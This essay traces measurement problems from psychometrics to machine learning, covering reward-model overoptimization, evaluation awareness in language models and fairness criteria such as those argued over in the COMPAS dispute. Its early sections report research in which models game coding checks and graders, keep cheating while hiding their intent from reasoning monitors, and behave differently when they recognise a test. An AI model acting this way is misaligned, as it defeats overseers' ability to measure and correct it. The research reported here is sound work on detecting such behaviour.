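In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far answers can be optimized against a reward model before they get worse. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimized answers against one of these proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold model served the same purpose as Koretz's audit test, because the optimization never used it directly.

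The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's, the gold score changed by approximately

- choosing the best of n answers: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d).

α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best answer helps until d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers, and does harm after that. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. The experiment can't show how far a gold model departs from what people want.

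*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several causes of such failures, two of which matter here. The first is luck, which inflates any score picked for being high. With normally distributed errors, luck would make the real gain smaller than the apparent one but wouldn't reverse it. The decline therefore points to the second cause, which is that a relationship can break down outside the range of the original data. A reward model's training data contains few answers like those that strong optimization produces.

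Developers can collect new preferences on the optimized answers and retrain the reward model. Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi tested repeated rounds of this in 2025. Overoptimization decreased as the reward models improved, but each round brought less benefit than the last. Language models that overoptimized early often failed to recover unless the researchers restarted training from the original model each round.

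Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found a worse outcome in 2025 when they optimized against a monitor. Their models sometimes cheated on coding tasks, for example by making the automated checks pass without solving the problem. A monitoring model that read their written reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only their actions caught 60%. The researchers then penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the monitor lost most of its value. This is close to what Campbell predicted for public statistics.

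Automated checks have similar weaknesses. In November 2026, peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with a flawed grader (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The model did much of the work outside the part of the program the grader timed, and tailored its solution to the test data. The tests took only a few days, and peralice calls the results tentative.

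### Subjects who know they are in a test

Psychologists have long worried that people behave differently when they know someone is studying them. In 1962 the American psychiatrist Martin Orne described trying to find a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave subjects 2,000 sheets of additions and said he would return eventually. They were still working five and a half hours later, when he gave up. Orne concluded that subjects want to be good subjects, so they look for clues about what the experimenter hopes to find. He called these clues demand characteristics.

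People can also distort questionnaire results by describing themselves too favorably. In 1953 Allen Edwards found a correlation of 0.87 between how desirable one group judged a trait to be and how often another group said they had it. In 1960 Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published a scale to detect this tendency. Its 33 items include admirable but improbable claims, such as never having intensely disliked anyone.

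Language models show a similar pattern on questionnaires. In 2024 Aadesh Salecha and colleagues gave several models a standard personality test and found that the models described themselves more flatteringly when given more questions at once, which made the test's purpose easier to guess. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.2 human standard deviations.

Newer models often suggest, unprompted, that they may be being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports that in 96% of the runs of one alignment test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings.

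*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure that comes closer than the 96% to showing how often the model behaved differently as a result. Anthropic's auditors examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

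*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' safety decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of what Edwards's work would suggest. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct purpose raised its success rate, and telling it a false one lowered it. Models that often stated a wrong purpose also tended to have the largest gaps between tests and real use. Orne had likewise emphasized what subjects think an experiment is about rather than the fact that they are in one.

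In peralice, adding one sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Both results are consistent with Orne's explanation, though they may seem to conflict with it, because the sentence also hinted at what the benchmark was measuring. The environment was an obvious trap, and other tests might give different results.

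### Psychologists' remedies

Scales like Crowne and Marlowe's would probably help least. In 1983 Robert McCrae and Paul Costa used such scales to correct people's self-descriptions, and the corrected scores generally agreed less well with their spouses' descriptions of them. Some people who say admirable things about themselves are telling the truth. Likewise, a model that never admits to bad behavior may be well behaved, or it may only have been trained to give that answer. The published scales are also probably in its training data.

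Psychologists also use cover stories. AISI built a tool that makes test settings look like real deployment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research during simulated work inside an AI company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 was less likely than Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mention that it might be in a test, but both could tell tests from deployment when asked. A model can therefore recognize a test without mentioning it, so its silence is weak evidence that the cover story worked.

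Orne interviewed subjects afterwards but warned of a "pact of ignorance" in which subjects don't admit to having guessed the purpose and experimenters don't press them, because neither wants to spoil the data. With a model, researchers can read its written reasoning instead, but that reasoning may also change under observation. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored.

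Another remedy is to observe people without their knowledge. In 1966 Eugene Webb, Campbell and two colleagues published a book of examples, which they called unobtrusive measures. One was to judge a museum exhibit's popularity by how fast the floor tiles in front of it wore out. OpenAI researchers use a similar idea in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*. They remove identifying details from real conversations and have a new model continue them from their openings. The users' real words give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. But the conversations were with an older model, so they may not include new uses, and a sample of ordinary conversations will contain few of the rare situations in which a mistake would be disastrous.

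Researchers can also run the same test on a model thousands of times, with and without a clue to its purpose, and the model starts each run with no memory of earlier ones. A person who has learned an experiment's purpose can't forget it. Anthropic has also suppressed a model's internal signals associated with awareness of a test. According to its account of Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, this moderately increased misaligned behavior. That suggests the ordinary test results were somewhat too favorable, unless the suppression also impaired the model in other ways.

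Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is more direct because it doesn't require knowing whether the model detects the test. But it works only for decisions that are common enough in real use to measure. For a model that might sabotage safety research once in a million tasks, there may be too few real cases to check the test against.

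## Can one score be fair to several groups at once?

Suppose the hiring firm's applicants come from two groups, and one group averages lower on the test. The gap might come from a fault in the test, such as wordy questions that penalize people who learned English late, or it might accurately predict a gap in the ratings. Such gaps became a legal matter in the United States after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial and other discrimination in employment. By 1976 psychologists had proposed more than a dozen definitions of a fair test or fair use of one. Machine-learning researchers proposed many of the same definitions after 2011, usually under new names.

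### Cleary's regression lines

Anne Cleary worked at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produced the SAT, an American college entrance exam. She called a test biased for a group if a single regression line fitted to everyone consistently predicts outcomes too high or too low for that group's members. If one group's employees regularly do better work than the firm's line predicts, the test is biased against them.

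Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, compared SAT scores with the later grades of Black and White students at three integrated colleges. Most colleges kept no record of race, so Cleary had people identify Black students from photographs. At two eastern colleges, the regression lines for the two groups did not differ significantly. At the third, in the southwest, a single line for both groups predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn, so the test was slightly biased in their favor. Cleary warned that three colleges could not represent the country, but Hutchinson and Mitchell note that later, larger studies also found that predictions for Black students were too high.

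Random error alone can make a common regression line overpredict for the lower-scoring group, even if every question works identically for both groups. When people from two groups get the same score, Kelley's formula gives a lower estimated true score to those from the group with the lower average. Roger Millsap proved a general version of this result in 1997, which *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) summarizes. When groups differ in ability, a test that measures ability the same way in both will almost always fail Cleary's criterion. One way to make such a test pass is to add questions that are unfairly hard for the lower-scoring group. Overprediction can also have other causes, such as poor support for some students after they enroll.

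### Rules for choosing people

Cleary's definition applies to a test, but in 1971 Robert Thorndike, who had warned about matched groups in 1942, argued that fairness depends on how an institution uses the scores. He proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in every group. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Robert Linn described a third rule that year but did not recommend it. Under that rule, the people selected from each group should be equally likely to succeed.

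Cole's *Bias in Selection* shows how far fairness rules can diverge. In one example, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. One regression line fits both groups, so the test meets Cleary's criterion, but 31% of the minority applicants would succeed, compared with 50% of the majority.

| Rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance (Cleary) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
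| Thorndike | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Equal shares of each group | 20% | 20% |

Under the first rule, a minority applicant who would succeed has about a one in ten chance of being selected, while a similar majority applicant has more than a one in three chance. Cole's rule gives both a 32% chance. Cole objected that selecting by predicted performance serves the institution and penalizes any group for which the test predicts poorly, because uncertain predictions stay close to the group's average. Cole's rule puts the burden on the institution, which has to admit more people from such a group until it finds a better test. In Cole's five examples, switching from an institution-centered rule to this one lowered the success rate among those selected by at most seven percentage points, from 88% to 81%.

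Both Thorndike's and Cole's rules depend on where the institution draws the line between success and failure. *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* shows that an institution can make any disparity in selection satisfy Thorndike's rule by choosing where to draw that line. In Cole's example, success means reaching the majority's average, and Thorndike's rule requires the minority's selection rate to be 62% of the majority's. Moving the line to two standard deviations above that average would lower the figure to 27%, and moving it to one standard deviation below would raise it to 82%.

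In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick paired Cole's condition with an equal chance of rejection for people who would fail, and Linn's with an equal chance of failure among those rejected. They recommended neither pair, because they thought the two conditions in each could hold together only in unusual circumstances.

### Darlington's four correlations

Richard Darlington had already shown in 1971 why such rules conflict. Let A be group membership, R the test score, Y the outcome, and r(A, R) the correlation between group and score. Darlington compared four definitions of a fair test, each of which requires a particular value of r(A, R). The table assumes a correlation of 0.2 between group and outcome and 0.5 between score and outcome. Its last column gives the gap in average scores that each definition requires if the groups are the same size.

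| Definition | Required r(A, R) | Here | Score gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cleary) | r(A, Y) / r(R, Y) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 (Thorndike) | r(A, Y) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | r(A, Y) × r(R, Y) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The groups' outcomes differ by 0.4 standard deviations, and Cleary's definition requires the scores to predict that whole gap. A difference of one standard deviation in score predicts only half a standard deviation in outcome, so the scores have to differ by 0.8. The third definition starts from the outcome instead. People whose outcomes differ by one standard deviation have scores that differ by half a standard deviation, so the outcome gap of 0.4 should produce a score gap of 0.2. Cole noted that the equal-opportunity rule satisfies this definition.

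The first definition divides by the test's correlation with the outcome and the third multiplies by it, so a weaker test means a larger required gap under the first and a smaller one under the third. The two agree only if that correlation is 1 or if group and outcome are uncorrelated. If the test correlates perfectly with the outcome, the first three definitions all require 0.2 and the fourth still requires zero. If group and outcome are uncorrelated, all four require zero. Darlington described the second definition as a compromise between the first and third, but warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

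### Race and sex in insurance prices

Insurers had argued about group differences much earlier. In 1881 Prudential, an American life insurer, began paying Black policyholders a third less than White ones for the same premiums, and several states then banned such discrimination. In 1896 Prudential's statistician, Frederick Hoffman, argued in *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* that Black Americans' high death rates came from inherited traits rather than living conditions and made them poor insurance risks. W. E. B. Du Bois and the mathematician Kelly Miller replied in 1897 that poverty and bad housing could explain the difference. Hoffman's death rates couldn't show which explanation was right, because race and living conditions were so closely related. They also described whole populations, while insurers accepted only applicants they judged healthy.

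Insurers' later defense of group pricing relied on actuarial fairness, the principle that people should pay in proportion to their expected claims:

fair premium = chance of a claim × average size of a claim.

Suppose young men have a 10% chance of a £5,000 car insurance claim and young women a 6% chance. Their fair premiums are £500 and £300. An insurer that ignores sex and has equal numbers of each would charge everyone £400, which also matches the average claim cost of the people who pay it. Recording annual mileage would produce a third set of prices. Requiring premiums to match average claim costs therefore can't determine which facts an insurer should use, much as Kelley's formula gives a person a different estimate for every group they belong to.

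In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that the department could not require women to contribute 14.84% more than men to its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court accepted the statistics but reasoned that the Civil Rights Act protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. When contributions are equal, women receive more from the fund on average, so the ruling put equal treatment ahead of contributions that reflect each sex's average lifespan.

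In *Test-Achats* (2011), the European Court of Justice reached a similar result by different reasoning. A 2004 directive had required equal premiums for men and women but let countries exempt insurers that had good data on risk. The court held that an exemption with no end date contradicted the directive's purpose, and declared it invalid from December 21, 2012. Insurers could still use facts correlated with sex, such as occupation.

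The main economic objection to such rulings is adverse selection. If men and women pay the same for an annuity, men get less for their money and may stop buying. This objection has little force for a compulsory scheme like the one in Manhart, because men could not leave it without leaving their jobs.

### The dispute over COMPAS

A similar conflict brought these ideas to public attention again in 2016. The news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, the commercial tool for estimating the risk of reoffending, using records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest within two years. Its published counts also allow a comparison by the criteria of the 1970s:

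| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| Rearrested, among those with such scores (Linn) | 63% | 59% |
| Such scores, among those rearrested (Cole) | 72% | 52% |
| Such scores, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Such scores per 100 people rearrested (Thorndike) | 114 | 88 |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS tool was biased because, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been scored as risky. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, answered that a medium or high score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness. Both relied on arrests, which are a flawed record of crime.

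In 2019 Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica's sample included some rearrested people who had not been followed for a full two years, but excluded people followed for equally short periods who had not been rearrested. This mistake raised the overall rearrest rate from 36% to 45%. It hardly affected the error rates behind ProPublica's argument, since those are calculated separately for people who were rearrested and people who weren't, but it inflated the figures behind Northpointe's argument.

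### Why the criteria conflict

Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that both sides' figures follow from a difference in rearrest rates. Let p be the share of a group that is rearrested. The false positive rate is the share of people not rearrested whom the tool flags, and the true positive rate is the share of people rearrested whom it flags. The predictive value is the share of flagged people who are rearrested. Then

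false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − predictive value) / predictive value] × true positive rate.

Suppose the predictive value is 0.6 and the true positive rate is 0.7 in both groups. If 50% of one group and 40% of the other are rearrested, their false positive rates must be 47% and 31%, respectively. A developer can equalize these rates only by letting the predictive value or the true positive rate differ between the groups.

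In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores that are probabilities. The proof takes a few lines. A score is calibrated within a group if, for example, 30% of the group's members with a score of 0.3 are rearrested. The group's average score must then equal its rearrest rate, p. Let the average score be x among people who are rearrested and y among people who aren't. Then

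p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, so y = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − x).

Suppose x and y are the same in two groups but p differs. The equation can then hold for both groups only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the score predicts perfectly. Darlington had found the same two exceptions, perfect prediction and no difference in outcomes, but this proof doesn't depend on correlations or normal curves.

The conflict can be small in practice. If the predictive value and true positive rate are both 0.8 in each group, and the outcome occurs in 30% of one group and 25% of the other, the false positive rates are 8.6% and 6.7%. Andrew Bell and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers who accept small gaps can often find models that nearly satisfy several criteria. COMPAS was a harder case because its predictions were weaker and the groups' rearrest rates differed more.

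Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts had found a related conflict in 2008, between fair questions and equal error rates. Suppose barely suitable applicants have a 60% chance of passing a test and clearly suitable ones 90%, whatever their group. The first group has 20 barely suitable and 60 clearly suitable members, and the second has 30 barely suitable and 10 clearly suitable. The test will pass 66 of the first group's 80 suitable members and 27 of the second group's 40, or 83% and 68%. People of equal ability have the same chance of passing, but the test still fails Cole's criterion because most of the second group's suitable members are only barely suitable.

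### Old criteria under new names

Hutchinson and Mitchell matched the criteria from testing with those in machine learning.

| In testing | In machine learning | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary; Darlington's first | Sufficiency | Outcomes of people with the same score |
| Darlington's third | Separation | Scores of people with the same outcome |
| Darlington's fourth | Independence, or demographic parity | Scores overall |
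| Cole | Equality of opportunity | Selection among those who would succeed |
| Linn | Predictive parity | Success among those selected |
| Petersen and Novick's first pair | Equalized odds, a form of separation | Selection among those who would succeed, and among those who would fail |
| Petersen and Novick's second pair | Sufficiency, applied to decisions | Success among those selected, and among those rejected |

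The Cleary and Darlington definitions match their machine-learning counterparts exactly only if the variables are jointly normal, because otherwise two variables can have zero correlation and still be dependent. Guion's 1966 definition, under which people with equal chances of success should have equal chances of being hired, is a special case of what Cynthia Dwork and colleagues called individual fairness in 2012. Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no machine-learning counterpart to Thorndike's ratio.

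### Finding unfair questions

All of these criteria compare scores or decisions with an outcome. Psychologists also developed a way to examine single questions without outcome data, but machine-learning researchers initially overlooked it. A question shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for another among people of equal ability. Since nobody can observe ability directly, test builders usually compare people with the same total score.

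*ETS Contributions to the Quantitative Assessment of Item, Test, and Score Fairness* (Dorans, 2013) reviews the methods used at ETS. One method compares two groups' odds of answering a question correctly among people with the same total score. Suppose the odds are 1.9 times as high in group A as in group B at every total score, as when 70% of A and 55% of B answer correctly. ETS multiplies the natural logarithm of this ratio by −2.35, which gives about −1.5. ETS starts to call a difference large at about this size, provided that chance can't easily explain it. Reviewers then look for a cause, such as an unfamiliar word, and may drop the question.

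Matching people on ability matters because a raw difference between groups in correct answers may reflect a difference in what they have learned. In 1984 ETS settled a lawsuit by the Golden Rule Insurance Company over a licensing exam for insurance agents. ETS agreed to prefer questions that Black and White candidates answered correctly at similar rates, without matching candidates on ability. ETS's president later called the settlement a mistake.

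If every question is equally unfair to a group, the method won't flag any of them, because the total score comes from those same questions. Its results can also be controversial. Inside Higher Ed reported that the College Board doubted a study that found SAT questions with different results for Black and White students of equal ability.

Hutchinson and Mitchell suggested a version for models. Among loan applicants with the same predicted chance of repayment, a developer could check whether one group has higher incomes than another. Such a difference is harder to interpret than one on a test, because a credit model combines many different kinds of facts. Two groups can have the same predicted chance of repayment but different incomes if they also differ in debts or savings.

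Later researchers have partly filled this gap. In *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, Tay, Woo and colleagues apply the idea to models that infer traits such as personality from text or video. They look for groups that receive different scores despite equal levels of the trait, and trace the difference to possible causes in the labels, the behavior recorded or the training procedure. They acknowledge that researchers still need to develop statistical procedures for this. In 2024 Youmi Suk and Kyung Han adapted tests for differential item functioning to check algorithms' decisions. Their tests compare people who are alike on a variable that the user considers a fair basis for the decision, though someone still has to justify that choice.

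### Uses and values

Machine-learning researchers also tended at first to treat fairness as a property of a model, although Thorndike, Cole and Linn had all tied fairness to how a score is used. The same score can have different consequences if the cutoff changes, or if officials use it to offer people help instead of detaining them. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", which state a model's intended uses and report its performance for different groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* treats the subject as a debate over whether particular uses of algorithms are fair. Narayanan's *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) goes further. It argues that an algorithm's statistics have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, so researchers should study the organization that uses the algorithm. The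 testing field has moved in the same direction, and *Educational Measurement* (2026) connects fairness with valid interpretation and use of scores for everyone who takes a test.

By the mid-1970s, psychologists were also saying that choosing between fairness criteria meant choosing between values. Darlington wanted decision-makers to state how much predicted performance they would give up to select another member of a disadvantaged group, and then to use that number. Linn wrote in 1976 that the values implicit in each model needed explicit discussion. Machine-learning researchers made similar arguments within a few years of the revival. Shira Mitchell, Eric Potash and Solon Barocas (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, catalogued the choices and assumptions behind the definitions, and Jacobs and Wallach treated fairness itself as a contested construct. Madaio, Mayfield and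 colleagues (2021), in *Beyond “Fairness”*, described the choice of metric as ultimately social and political. They added that equal accuracy can't justify a prediction that students would not want anyone to make.

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, complains that most definitions of fairness still reflect the interests of decision-makers, such as profit, and proposes measuring how automated decisions change people's welfare. Cole made a similar complaint about selection by predicted performance half a century earlier. Researchers now discuss values much more openly than they did in 2016, but they have not agreed on how to choose between them.

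### Why the first debate stopped

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fair selection. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, work on new definitions of fairness seems to have stopped almost immediately afterwards. Petersen and Novick had argued that institutions should state the value of each possible result, such as hiring a successful minority applicant, and choose the rule with the highest expected value. This approach is consistent, but it moves the disagreement to the values, which statisticians have no special authority to set. Cole concluded in 2001 that decades of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair. Differential item functioning was a more manageable task for test companies, because they could investigate test questions with their own data.

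US agencies had to act anyway, and in 1978 they adopted guidelines that treat a group's selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Computer scientists often use this figure to check compliance with the law, but *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that it isn't a legal rule for establishing discrimination. In 1981 the US Employment Service began reporting job applicants' scores as percentiles within their own racial or ethnic group, and in 1991 Congress banned the practice. The ban also makes it hard for an American employer to follow Thorndike's or Cole's rule, because both usually require different cutoffs for different groups.

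### What the second debate added

The newer researchers renamed old criteria, but they also wrote more general impossibility proofs than Darlington's and built procedures that make a model satisfy a chosen criterion and measure the resulting loss. In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro applied several criteria to American credit scores. Under their assumptions about profit, a lender that gave creditworthy applicants of every race an equal chance of a loan would keep about 93% of its maximum profit. It would keep 80% under equalized odds and 70% under equal approval rates. People can't tell from these figures which rule is right, but they can debate the rules knowing how much profit each would give up. Cole had made similar calculations only for invented applicants.

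More recent researchers have also persuaded some companies to change their products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. After the results became public, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and found that the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points.

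Better accuracy also reduces the conflict between several of the criteria. If the test in Darlington's example had a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome instead of 0.5, the first three definitions would require correlations of 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18 between group and score. But such accuracy is much harder to reach when predicting what people will do. COMPAS was correct for 65% of the defendants in ProPublica's data. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that volunteers recruited online did about as well when given a short description of each defendant.

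## Why did the lessons have to be relearned, and what was lost?

When Hardt, Price and Srebro defined equality of opportunity in 2016, they repeated a rule that Cole had published in 1973. Other old results reached machine learning with credit to their originators. Reference lists give some evidence of whether researchers rediscovered a result or borrowed it. A citation shows that they knew the older work, while a missing citation is weaker evidence that they didn't, because people don't cite everything they have read.

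### What researchers cited

Researchers working on crowdsourced labels borrowed most openly. Snow and colleagues (2008) and Raykar and colleagues (2010) both cited Dawid and Skene and built on their method.

Zadrozny cited Heckman on selection bias and a textbook on missing data by Roderick Little and Donald Rubin, but not Horvitz and Thompson, although the paper's correction is essentially their estimator. On samples of charity donations that overrepresented people with high incomes, the correction brought the estimated average back to the true one, $15.62. Survey statisticians had for decades used weights to account for cases that were missing altogether, such as people who never answered a survey. But Zadrozny thought statisticians who worked on missing data were mostly concerned with cases that lacked only some features.

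Engstrom and colleagues cited Maurice Quenouille and John Tukey for the jackknife, and a 1981 book on attitude surveys for the effects of answer order. They also thanked the statistician Will Fithian for advice. They were well read in statistics and still derived Thorndike's result about matched groups for themselves.

Fairness researchers borrowed some older ideas and reinvented others. Chouldechova wrote in the first version of the 2016 paper on risk scores that the fairness criterion under discussion came from educational and psychological testing. Equality of opportunity was probably a reinvention, since Hutchinson and Mitchell describe many of the older insights as largely overlooked. Perdomo and colleagues drew on sociologists for performative prediction, but the 1954 theorems about public forecasts were added only in the 2023 review. More recently, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized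 Item-Level Data Releases* cited Cronbach and Meehl and the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the testing profession's rules.

| Machine-learning paper | Older work it drew on | Closest older result it left out | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and colleagues; Raykar and colleagues | Dawid and Skene | | Open borrowing |
| Chouldechova | Fairness in testing | | Open borrowing |
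| *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* | Cronbach and Meehl; the *Standards* | | Open borrowing |
| Zadrozny | Heckman; Little and Rubin | Horvitz and Thompson's estimator | Partial borrowing |
| Perdomo and colleagues | Sociology of performativity | The 1954 theorems | Partial borrowing |
| Engstrom and colleagues | The jackknife; matching in causal inference | Kelley's formula; Thorndike's warning | Reinvention |
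| Hardt, Price and Srebro | | Cole's rule | Probably reinvention |

This small, hand-picked set can't show how common each route is, but it suggests that researchers adopt procedures more readily than warnings. Dawid and Skene offered a method that a developer could run to get better labels, while Thorndike offered a reason to distrust a study. Cole's rule is an exception, since it was a usable formula and still got lost. Personal contacts may have mattered as much. Zadrozny, for example, thanks a doctoral adviser, Charles Elkan, for the introduction to sample selection bias.

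### Two cultures of statistics

Breiman (2001), a statistician who sided with the computer scientists, gave the best-known explanation for the separation. In *Statistical Modeling*, he divided people who analyze data into two cultures. Those in the first assume a formula for how nature produces an outcome, estimate its parameters and interpret them. Those in the second treat nature as a black box and judge a formula by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and thought it had led them to questionable conclusions. In one study of sex discrimination in university salaries, the analysts ran a regression with 25 other variables and found a significant coefficient for sex. Breiman said people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether the data could answer the question.

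The second culture had its own blind spot. Breiman wrote that its theory assumed only that the data are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. If training cases and future cases come from the same distribution, selection bias is not a concern. Errors in the recorded outcome also go unnoticed, because the formula only has to predict what was recorded.

In many early applications this did little harm. As a consultant in the 1970s, Breiman helped the US Environmental Protection Agency detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which are inexpensive to measure. The agency had spectra for 30,000 compounds of known structure. Breiman trained a decision tree on 25,000 of them, tested it on the other 5,000 and got 95% accuracy. What it means for a molecule to contain chlorine is clear, and the labels for handwritten digits and spoken words are nearly as clear. Problems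 arose when developers applied the same habits to patients, borrowers and defendants, whose records depend on what other people decided about them.

Statisticians raised the problem at the time. In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, David Cox wrote that an analyst should first ask what the data mean, how the cases were obtained, whether measurement errors distort the data and why some are missing. He suspected that weak data and study design often limit a conclusion more than weak analysis does. Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac largely agreed with Breiman, but warned that a test sample is usually a random sample of current customers, though it is supposed to represent future ones. The company rebuilt some of its main models every 18 to 24 months for this reason.

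In *The Two Cultures*, Kass (2021) recalls that computer scientists largely ignored traditional statistics and often succeeded anyway. *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the field as only beginning to confront the ways its models are wrong.

But an interest in prediction can't be the whole explanation. Actuaries and personnel psychologists were predicting too, yet actuaries developed select tables and psychologists worked out the criterion problem. The predictive culture also came partly from statistics itself; Jones, in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, traces it to parts of applied statistics, artificial intelligence and database management from the 1950s onward. A more important difference may be what happens after the prediction. An insurer loses money if it misjudges its new customers, whereas a researcher's job is done once the program does well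 on a shared test set.

### The common task

Shared test sets became central to American research on speech and language in the 1980s, after a long period of distrust. John Pierce, a manager at Bell Labs, had complained that engineers in the field built elaborate systems that did little and taught nobody anything. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Charles Wayne with restarting government funding in the mid-1980s by emphasizing evaluation. They think no other kind of program could have won American funding at the time.

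*Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018) explains how the "common task" method worked. The organizers first published a detailed task definition and scoring plan, which they had discussed with researchers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a neutral government agency, wrote the scoring software. Competitors received training data and a practice test at the start, but NIST withheld the final test data. After each round, everyone had to explain their methods to the sponsor and each other.

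Some researchers compared this to being back in first grade, but it changed how they worked. Because the scoring software was public, people who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. Groups without funding joined too. Liberman reports that error rates typically fell by a fixed percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements, until they approached a limit set by the task and the quality of the data. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has organized most of its speech and language research this way since 1987, according to a 2011 conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The abstract adds that a precaution against fraud turned out to speed up communication and make it easier for newcomers to join.

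The same arrangement gave competitors little reason to study measurement or selection. By the time a contest began, somebody had already chosen the cases, the labels and the scoring rule. Competitors got credit for cutting the error rate by 1%, but not for proving that the labels recorded the wrong thing. This account fits the timing, but it rests mostly on participants' recollections, and nobody can test what would have happened in the 1980s without DARPA.

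Later benchmarks also copied only part of the original method, keeping the shared data and the single number but not the secret test or the neutral scorer. Anyone can download the test answers for MMLU or for GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark, and companies usually score their own models on both benchmarks.

### Psychologists and computer scientists

Separate journals and training made the older work hard to find. A developer who searches for "label noise" won't come across "criterion contamination", and a course on neural networks has no obvious place for Thorndike's pupils.

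*Knowing how to measure*, an essay on AI and cognitive science, blames an early disappointment for the need to relearn these lessons. In the late 1950s, AI researchers asked cognitive scientists how the mind worked and built programs based on the answers, which were wrong. Contact between the fields then stopped for about a decade. According to the essay, the computer scientists had asked the wrong question, because psychologists' real expertise was in measuring behavior. The essay says that anyone who collects labels from people is running a psychology experiment on the labelers, usually without realizing it.

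The freeze can't have been complete. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early neural network called the perceptron, was a psychologist. So was David Rumelhart, who helped popularize the standard method of training neural networks in 1986. But they brought theories of learning and perception rather than test theory, which supports the essay's main point. Distance between fields also only partly explains why the lessons had to be relearned, since Kahneman had to repeat Thorndike's warning to psychologists themselves.

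### Illusory progress and real progress

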